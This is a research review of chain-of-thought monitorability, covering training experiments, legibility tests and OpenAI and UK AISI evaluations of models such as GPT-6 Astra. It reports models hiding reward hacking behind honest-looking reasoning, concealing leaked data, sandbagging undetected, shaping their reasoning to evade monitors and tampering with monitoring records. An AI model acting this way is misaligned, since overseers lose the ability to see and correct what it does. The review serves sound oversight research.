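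Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the weight on the KL penalty (0 or 0.02). Both models learned to cheat at similar rates, but the one trained with the penalty was much more likely to reason as if it were solving the problem properly and then cheat. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same difference. The researchers do not claim to have established the effect, since they had not repeated the comparison with more random seeds.

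Conflicting rewards are a plausible explanation. A reference model trained on ordinary text and worked solutions rarely writes out a plan to cheat, so the KL penalty discourages writing one, while the output reward still favors cheating. The model can satisfy both by writing honest-looking reasoning and then cheating. If that is right, a stronger KL penalty could keep the reasoning legible but make it less faithful, which would leave an overseer worse off.

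### Accidents during developers' own training

Developers can also expose the chain of thought to the reward by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that did so in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents were the main reason. It puts more weight on the models' failure to distinguish sharply between thinking and output, which would make it easy for training on the output to change the thinking too.

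OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let some grader models see the chain of thought during training. It found no measurable effect on the grades, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood mostly agrees that the damage was probably small, but points out that these measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected responses, and the grader marked down only those. Training could then remove the mentions without changing the overall score. Production runs are also so large that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more reinforcement learning than most experiments on obfuscation.

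Google found a clear effect in a much smaller run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

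Over the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there would have been about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model's text mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. Still, the text mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, so the obfuscation was far less complete than in OpenAI's experiment.

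Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. One pair of runs is limited evidence, but this is the difference one would expect if penalising the text gradually makes a model less open and a reward that does not depend on the text has no such effect. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

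## Tests of whether others can follow released models' reasoning

The training experiments mostly used small models and short runs, while released models have had much more reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested how readable released models' reasoning still is by having a strong model grade it, giving parts of it to weaker models, and occasionally asking people. These tests cover only the reasoning that a model writes down.

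### R1-Zero and the cost of keeping to one language

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a reward that depended almost entirely on outcomes. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability and the mixing of English and Chinese among the model's faults. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly in those two languages.

DeepSeek took several steps to make R1 easier to read. R1 first imitated thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Its reinforcement learning then included a language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek added to the reward for correctness:

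language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek's language reward would give 0.9 to a reasoning chain with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones on an English question. Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct chains for another round of imitation. It left out any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the raw output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek needed this filter partly because the language reward measures only the share of words in the right language, so nonsense made of English words earns as much as clear English prose.

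To find out how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning with and without it on a 7-billion-parameter model, about a hundredth of R1's size. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. The effect on performance might be different for a model of R1's size.

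Comparing R1-Zero with R1 doesn't give a better estimate, because the language reward was only one of many differences between them. R1 did slightly better on the 2024 AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) but worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). An early version of R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of worked examples it had imitated.

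The amount of language mixing depends on how researchers run the models. Li, Xin and colleagues found more mixing in R1 (27% of answers to Chinese problems) than in R1-Zero (11%), but they had made each model always choose its most probable next token. DeepSeek avoids that setting because it makes models with long chains of thought more repetitive and their scores less stable.

### Gibberish before a coherent answer

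Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote chains of thought that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger models tended to be less legible, and legibility also fell as questions got harder. If that is right, monitoring would work least well on hard problems, where people need it most.

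DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to R1's final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. This plausibly explains why R1's final answers are clearer than its reasoning. A user who reads only the answer would not notice that the reasoning is hard to follow.

Jose had GPT-4o score each chain, with higher scores for less legible text. For the main R1 result, R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had used R1 a good deal and rarely seen such gibberish, and suspected that the company running the model for Jose had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different company's server:

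| | Jose's run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

GPT-4o graded the remaining answers as partially correct. The difference was largest on the questions where Jose's chains had scored worst, averaging 7 or more. R1 got 78% of these wrong in Jose's run and 48% in the rerun. Both servers apparently used the same compressed form of the model, so compression is unlikely to explain the gap.

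This convinced Jose that bad server setups had contaminated the results. Jose added that the grader had also given high scores to some chains that were legible but hard to follow. The evidence that R1 reasons in gibberish is therefore weak. Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the server, but isn't confident of this. The other comparisons are also less reliable than they looked. A faulty server could exaggerate the gap between R1 and Claude, and it would have more chances to go wrong on harder questions if those lead to longer chains.

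### Whether the illegible text helped

Two of Jose's other results seem to conflict. Cutting chains off at a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But when Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, the more legible chains were overall about as likely to be right as the less legible ones.

Both can be true because they come from different comparisons. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it finishes its reasoning, whether or not the middle turns into gibberish, but only 38% of the time when it has to stop in the middle. Cutting the chains would then lower accuracy by about 53% in relative terms, even though legibility made no difference among complete chains. The drop would show that the model needed something after the cut, but not that it needed the text to be illegible.

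The loss from cutting illegible chains early also doesn't show that the gibberish mattered, because the cut can also remove readable work that comes later. On the AIME problems in *Reasoning that Travels*, models that had to answer immediately from a partial chain rarely succeeded before the chain had stated the answer, so cutting almost any chain early would lower accuracy on problems like these. A fairer test would cut legible chains at the same points and compare the losses.

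The lack of an overall correlation could also hide effects that cancel out. Jose found that accuracy rose or fell with legibility on many individual questions. Some of these correlations are probably noise, since with 100 answers per question, a correlation of at least 0.2 in either direction would appear by chance on about one question in 20.

Jose considers three explanations for the illegible text. It might be steganography, with the model hiding useful information in text that looks meaningless. It might consist of vestigial tokens, leftover habits that do nothing. Or it might be an artefact of training. The rerun suggests a fourth explanation, faulty servers, which now looks like the best one for R1.

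The rerun is also evidence against the idea that R1's gibberish was a useful private notation. If the gibberish had worked better than prose, removing it should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose. Jose points out that a model could still benefit from illegible text even if clear text would have helped more, and that this would be worrying if the monitor could not read it. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish did nothing, but did not test this.

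### The odd vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's older o3 model wrote the strangest reasoning text that doesn't seem to come from a faulty server, with phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* disagree about the cause but agree that the odd words were common. On GPQA questions, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text.

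One commenter, who had worked on these measurements, attributes o3's strange language to two stages of training. During the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, its vocabulary drifted as new terms appeared and took on new meanings. The long repetitive strings, which are the most notorious examples, seem to have come mostly from later safety training that acted directly on the chain of thought. If so, the earlier drift is good evidence about the effects of outcome-only reward, unlike the repetitive strings, which are poor evidence.

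Another commenter considers o3 an outlier because models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others write much closer to ordinary English, and some of them probably had far more reinforcement learning. On this view, o3 started with bad habits, which later OpenAI models may have inherited by training on its reasoning. The reply is that the other developers may have trained their models to write readable reasoning without disclosing it. That could well be true, but, as the second commenter complains, it also means that no readable model could count as evidence against drift.

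Later OpenAI models sometimes mix foreign words into their English reasoning, which is a milder oddity. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences, as they did in the Chinese models' mixed text, but they appeared more often when the model was stuck in a loop.

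### Handing partial reasoning to weaker models

A chain of thought can be in good English and still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. To test for this, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models answering 7,033 questions from MATH, GPQA and the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They cut the chains off at many points and gave the partial reasoning to two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which could write up to 1,024 tokens of their own before answering.

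The main measure, transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cut points. For the odd-numbers question, with cuts at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text, sample A (the clear solution) scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 if a weak model can finish it from the 50% cut onwards. Sample B (the gibberish) scores 0.25 if the model can answer only once it has seen "25,00".

A chain that began with "2500" would score 1 without explaining anything, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second measure of how evenly the weak models' first correct answers are spread over the cut points. It is 0 if those answers always come at the same point and 1 if they are equally likely to come at every point.

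The paper's abstract states that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. The full ranking is less tidy:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
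| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model ranks second to last on transfer utility, but the next two most accurate after the GPT-OSS pair rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The rank correlation in this table is about −0.17, and it becomes slightly positive without the two GPT-OSS models. With so few models, any of these correlations could easily arise by chance. The results are therefore better evidence that the GPT-OSS models leave out steps than that capable models generally do.

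Length is a better predictor of transfer utility. The four models with the highest transfer utility are among the five that write the most. This fits the idea that terse reasoning skips steps a weaker reader needs, although adjusting for length changed the ranking only moderately. The ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers excluded every cut made after the correct answer had appeared, or when they used a stronger third reader.

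The weak models' own knowledge can raise the scores, especially on multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning that Travels*, models answering multiple-choice questions from partial reasoning usually got them right before the answer appeared in it, and some did well with no reasoning to read. Roytburg and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring every model on the same questions with the same readers. But they used only questions that all 12 models had answered correctly. Those are likely to be easier questions, on which a model has less need to write down its reasoning.

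They also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well weak models can monitor reasoning for errors. Weak models read whole chains and judged whether the answers were right. Some of the wrong chains were natural failures, and others contained an error that a larger model had planted. In mathematics, transfer utility strongly predicted how often the chains a monitor flagged were actually wrong, with a correlation of about 0.9 for Phi-3-Mini. On natural errors, the monitor's overall score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.85 for R1's chains and only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's.

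On the LSAT, chains with higher transfer utility led to fewer false alarms but did not help the monitor catch more errors. On GPQA, the benefit disappeared after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because checking graduate-level science takes facts that the weak models don't have and the chain can't supply. A weak model may therefore be able to continue a chain easily without being able to check it.

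### Grading readability with a strong model

Emmons and colleagues reach a much more reassuring conclusion. They had a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score reasoning chains for legibility and coverage on difficult questions, and kept only the chains that led to correct answers. To check the grader, they spoiled good chains by encoding the text, replacing words with nonsense or deleting steps, and found that the scores fell as they should.

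Expressed as percentages of full marks, the results for unaltered chains were:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. Chains lost marks mostly for repetitive or convoluted reasoning, though R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The gaps in coverage seem more serious. Some of R1's chains lacked most of the necessary calculations, and Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess a crucial step and hide the guess.

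R1's score of 99.2% is hard to reconcile with Jose's original findings but is consistent with the rerun. Excluding wrong answers would also have raised the score, because about 70% of the most illegible chains in Jose's data ended in wrong answers. Emmons and colleagues exclude them to separate illegibility from a model's general confusion on questions it can't solve. This exclusion makes the scores too optimistic for an overseer who doesn't know which answers are right.

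GPT-OSS-120B gets nearly full marks here but comes 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Both results could be right, because a strong grader can fill in a missing step without detecting that it was missing, whereas a weak model gets stuck. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability determines which steps a chain can skip without losing marks for coverage. As graders improve, their scores could therefore become a worse guide to what people can follow.

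The limited evidence from people suggests that the grades are too generous. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated how well they understood one of four kinds of text. R1's raw reasoning scored lowest, at 3.46, while summaries of it scored 4.55. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning about medical calculations. These participants rated GPT-OSS-20B's steps significantly less clear than those of another open model, which is consistent with its low transfer utility. Both studies relied on people's own ratings of how well they understood the reasoning and did not require them to find errors in it.

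### Comparing finished models

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, pretraining text, the examples they were trained to imitate and any rewards for style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1's reasoning is difficult to explain, even though its parameters are public, because DeepSeek is secretive about the training data. Claude's good legibility is also weak evidence about the effect of outcome-only reward, because Anthropic reportedly rewarded the chain of thought directly in earlier models and used those models' reasoning as a starting point for later ones.

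R1 ranks third for transfer utility, while its distilled version, which learned only by imitating reasoning that DeepSeek had collected and had no reinforcement learning of its own, ranks 10th. Neither this comparison nor the low rank of GPT-OSS-120B is good evidence of whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier or harder to follow. Roytburg and colleagues also had to leave out the leading closed models because outsiders can see only summaries of their reasoning.

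Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning avoids most of these problems. Pal and colleagues did this with two small models, which they trained on medical calculations with a reward for correct answers. They removed any statement of the answer from each model's reasoning, gave the reasoning to five other models, and measured how often the five agreed with one another and how often they were right.

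| Source of the reasoning | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% | 39% | 30% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25% | 46% | 25% | 44% |

After training, both models' reasoning led other models to a shared answer more often, whereas a drift into private language would have made them agree less. The DeepSeek model's reasoning became more persuasive to the other models but no more useful, since they agreed far more often without being right more often.

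## Measurements of how well frontier models can be monitored

A readable chain of thought is useless to an overseer if the model leaves out the part that matters or solves the task without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI and UK AISI have therefore tried to measure monitorability more directly, by checking whether a monitor catches what a model is doing and by testing the abilities a model would need to evade the monitor. The results were mostly reassuring until early 2026 but have since become considerably worse, and reinforcement learning seems to explain only part of the change.

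### Two reasons why monitoring works

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and UK AISI, among others, warns that the opportunity to read a model's reasoning may be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect that opportunity.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk later that year, the paper's first author, Korbak (2025), argued that models' reasoning can be monitored because transformers have to write it out on difficult tasks (the necessity argument) and because models struggle to keep information out of it even when told to. Korbak also listed four threats to this monitoring: drift away from legible English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, indirect pressure, and new designs that reason in the model's internal state instead of in text.

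Researchers can test how far each of the two reasons still holds. No-CoT capability is how difficult a task a model can complete without writing out any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well a model can shape or restrict what its chain of thought says when asked to. An overseer wants both to be low. A model that scored high on both would no longer have to write down everything it was doing, though it might still do so.

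### Three kinds of test

In December 2025, OpenAI published a large set of direct tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads some of the record and answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three kinds:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
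- A process test uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can only be solved with certain theorems. The monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test uses a result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score is g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Xiong and colleagues used the same score for their small models. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. The researchers judged frontier models to be generally but not perfectly monitorable.

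They also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale developers then used, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. This is stronger evidence than a similar result from a small model trained for a few hundred steps, but it doesn't rule out a later decline. A shift towards opaque text can be hard to see early on, as it was in the two-style calculation.

In intervention tests, it can be hard to establish that a hint changed a particular answer, because a model's answers vary between attempts even without a hint. A monitor may therefore be penalized for missing an effect that was only noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and a filtering method that makes the scores less sensitive to such cases.

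### Early results on controllability

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on whether models can control their chains of thought. The test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction for how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words, using only lowercase, or adding a given word to every sentence.

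Models were bad at following such instructions in their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 2.7% of the time, but it followed them 61.9% of the time in its final output, so it evidently understood them.

Controllability also fell with more reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that an outcome-only reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning follows instructions, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping that ability. Lower controllability would help the overseer, because a model that can't avoid a word in its reasoning when asked probably can't hide a plan there either. Length may also contribute, since longer chains of thought are harder to control and reinforcement learning often makes them longer.

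OpenAI concluded that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this could change. If agents became able to reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was watching, tests would overestimate how safe they were.

At least one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already an exception. Cheng points out that it has very strong control over its chain of thought, and in October 2026 considered that control stronger than any current model's. Nobody knew this when the model came out because CoT-Control did not exist yet. According to Cheng, even weaker Gemini models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do. So although many models had low controllability in early 2026, it was not safe to assume that reasoning models in general did.

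### GPT-6 Astra when nobody asks it to hide

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the decline most clearly. OpenAI published it in September with what was then its most capable public model. The company ran its suite on Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with three monitors. One read only the chain of thought, one saw only the actions and outputs, and one saw everything. Astra scored lower than Sol with the chain-of-thought monitor for most reasoning lengths, and lower with the monitor that saw everything for most output lengths. It scored higher with the monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

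Most of the loss came from Astra writing less. Its chains were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly so. For example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when there is reasoning to read, catches none when there isn't, and correctly clears 90% of innocent cases. If the model always writes some reasoning, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 30% of the misbehaving responses have an empty chain, the true positive rate falls to 0.63 and the score to 0.57, even though the reasoning the model does write is as revealing as before.

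To separate the effect of length from that of content, OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. On several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote at length. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on a set of health questions in which the intervention was a patient's opinion. In these cases the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, which is a loss of faithfulness that more text would not fix.

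The wording of the reasoning also changed on coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Sol tended to describe a workaround openly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary modular programming. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate obfuscation, but Astra's reasoning is more ambiguous than Sol's.

Astra's better score for action-only monitoring reflects a real improvement on only two sets of questions, where its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In one test, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to leak confidential figures while doing another job. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image metadata. Astra also tried to hide them, but it usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in the page's code, so the monitor caught it more often.

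### GPT-6 Astra under instructions to hide

OpenAI also tested what Astra could do if it tried to avoid detection. On CoT-Control, among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Restricting the comparison to one range of lengths removes the advantage Astra would otherwise have had from its shorter chains, which are easier to control.

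In one printed example of this ability, Astra alternated capital and lowercase letters throughout its work on a physics problem about decaying particles. In another, it was asked not to think about a trivia question, so it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then gave the right answer. A grader would presumably find the second chain of thought very easy to read, even though it has nothing to do with the answer.

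How much this helps a model to evade monitoring depends on whether its actions give it away:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor reading only the chain of thought | Monitor that also sees actions and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server, with no mention of monitoring | Catches every successful attack | Catches every successful attack |
| The same, after a message that a monitor reads its reasoning | Misses some | Catches every successful attack |
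| Do badly on multiple-choice questions and avoid detection | Catches fewer than 11% of cases | Catches almost none |
| Do badly on programming tasks and avoid detection | Catches none | Catches 2.1% |

The decoy server is more surprising because the message only mentioned the monitor and did not ask Astra to evade it. Astra still wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks contained none, even at the highest reasoning-effort settings. Baker and colleagues needed a training penalty to stop an agent from writing about its cheating, whereas here one sentence in the prompt made the reasoning sparser. However, OpenAI had instructed Astra to attack, since it rarely did so unprompted.

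Sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, is a much harder case for an overseer. When told to sandbag, Sol and Astra both lowered their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging, even when Sol was trying to avoid detection. If the chain of thought doesn't reveal the sandbagging, there is little other evidence of it, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Undetected sandbagging could therefore distort any other test in the system card that depends on the model doing its best.

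OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job and hide the answer in its code. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the secret work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Overseers can therefore still rely on the necessity argument when misbehaviour takes a lot of reasoning. The remaining question is how much a model can do without writing its reasoning out.

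### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

UK AISI uses competition mathematics to measure how capable a model is without a chain of thought. The model has to answer immediately, and researchers estimate how long a strong competition student would need for each problem. The model's time horizon is the estimated student time at which it gets half the problems right.

OpenAI's system card for Astra lists a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI cautioned that it had little time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its figure. UK AISI's December report has somewhat higher estimates. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the new estimates are about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any model tested before it. The September comparison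 was with Sol alone, which may explain why its lower figure differs. In both comparisons, the horizon grew about seven- to ninefold.

These minutes measure how long the problems take people, not how long the model thinks. A problem may take a student half an hour because the key idea is hard to find, while a model that recognises the idea at once may need only a short calculation. It is also unclear how results in mathematics translate to sabotage. Planning an attack over many steps involves reacting to things the model could not have foreseen, and a 30-minute horizon on competition problems doesn't mean that a model could silently plan for 30 minutes. Still, the trend is bad for monitoring, and OpenAI saw the same thing in its own tests. When prevented from reasoning, Astra could do far more than earlier models could, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so gave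 it no opportunity to reason in the output instead.

UK AISI's other tests of Astra mostly agree with OpenAI's. Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, but did much worse when the reasoning was long. These percentages are higher than OpenAI's, but the two tests may have used different instructions or lengths.

The institute also read Astra's raw reasoning. It was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases, but a reader could generally follow it. Some of those phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. The institute also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task. Of the measurements in this section, these findings come closest to showing the private shorthand that outcome-only reward could in theory produce, but Astra's reasoning is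 still much easier to follow than sample B.

Limited access can make a model hard to monitor even when its reasoning is legible. Outsiders see summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing during UK AISI's long cybersecurity tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's December report

The institute's December report covers several developers' models, which helps show whether Astra was an exception. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated escapes from restricted computing environments, recent models also evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones did when it had access only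 to their actions.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the previous version. Some models now also take into account that they may be watched. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Nearly all the evidence on controllability comes from models that researchers told to control their reasoning. The institute has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

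Some evidence from real use is also reassuring. OpenAI reported that agents built on Astra had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken monitoring of OpenAI's internal systems. Their reasoning stayed transparent while they did so. The evaluation group METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

### How much of the decline comes from reinforcement learning

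OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. The two have mostly different causes. No-CoT capability improves with better pretraining and some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but based on them, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as the models become more intelligent.

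The measure of pretraining here is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / N)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of 0.125 has a perplexity of 8.

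Lower perplexity might go with more silent reasoning because human text often gives conclusions without the working, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them anyway. For example, to give "408" a high probability in the sentence "17 × 24 is 408", the model must work out the product in a single forward pass. If so, no-CoT capability would be very hard to avoid, because it would be a by-product of predicting text, the most basic thing that developers train language models to do.

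draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and the no-CoT capability of the finished models, and wants every frontier developer to publish the relationship. A correlation across models can mislead, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. But it agrees with OpenAI's own study, and there is a plausible mechanism.

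Astra's architecture may also have made a difference. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times before producing each token. If that is right, the necessity argument is weaker for Astra than for earlier models, because it depends on how many steps a model can take between one written token and the next. Running the layers four times, for example, would make the longest hidden calculation per token roughly four times as long.

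The findings on how reinforcement learning affects controllability seem to contradict each other. In the March results, more reinforcement learning meant less controllability. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability increased, especially over the course of reinforcement learning, "unlike previous models". The November study found that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, which is compatible with both results if the effect depends on the model and on what the training contains.

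OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September. It was fairly confident that no significant reward had acted directly on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the increase. It also noticed that controllability had risen together with no-CoT capability, which may help reconcile the findings. The models in the March study needed their chains of thought for most of the problems, so an instruction to write differently interfered with solving them, and more training on difficult problems would have made the text more closely tied to the solution. A model that can do much of the work without a chain of thought can write in alternating capitals, or about dust and sunlight, and still reach the answer. The same reinforcement learning could therefore lower controllability in one model and raise it in another.

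This explanation is a guess, and there are others. Astra's chains may have become shorter during training, which alone would raise its score, although comparing finished models at equal lengths shows that length can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning for recent models may also include many more tasks that reward following instructions, and the habit could spread from the output to the reasoning. Redwood Research's concern about models that don't distinguish sharply between thinking and output would apply here too. An experiment could test these possibilities by giving the same reinforcement learning to two base models with different no-CoT capabilities. If the explanation above is right, control should rise only in the stronger one.

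Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only cause of the decline in Astra's scores, and perhaps not the main one. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter and less informative chains of thought, because the model has less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to. The lower need comes mainly from pretraining and architecture. Reinforcement learning could well cause the lower tendency, since a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to write out reasoning when it no longer needs to. Yu and colleagues saw this in their small models, whose written reasoning became empty on puzzles they could solve without it. If the same is happening in Astra, outcome-only reward does little harm to monitoring while models need their chains of thought, and more as pretraining reduces that need.

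### What experts expected

Before Astra came out, UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations about these risks. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and rates each for how likely it is and how much harm it would do before AI research is fully automated. It mainly concludes that oversight relies on properties that AI systems merely happen to have now, such as reasoning in readable text. Many of these will probably erode, and the methods that might replace them, such as reading a model's internal activity, are not mature enough.

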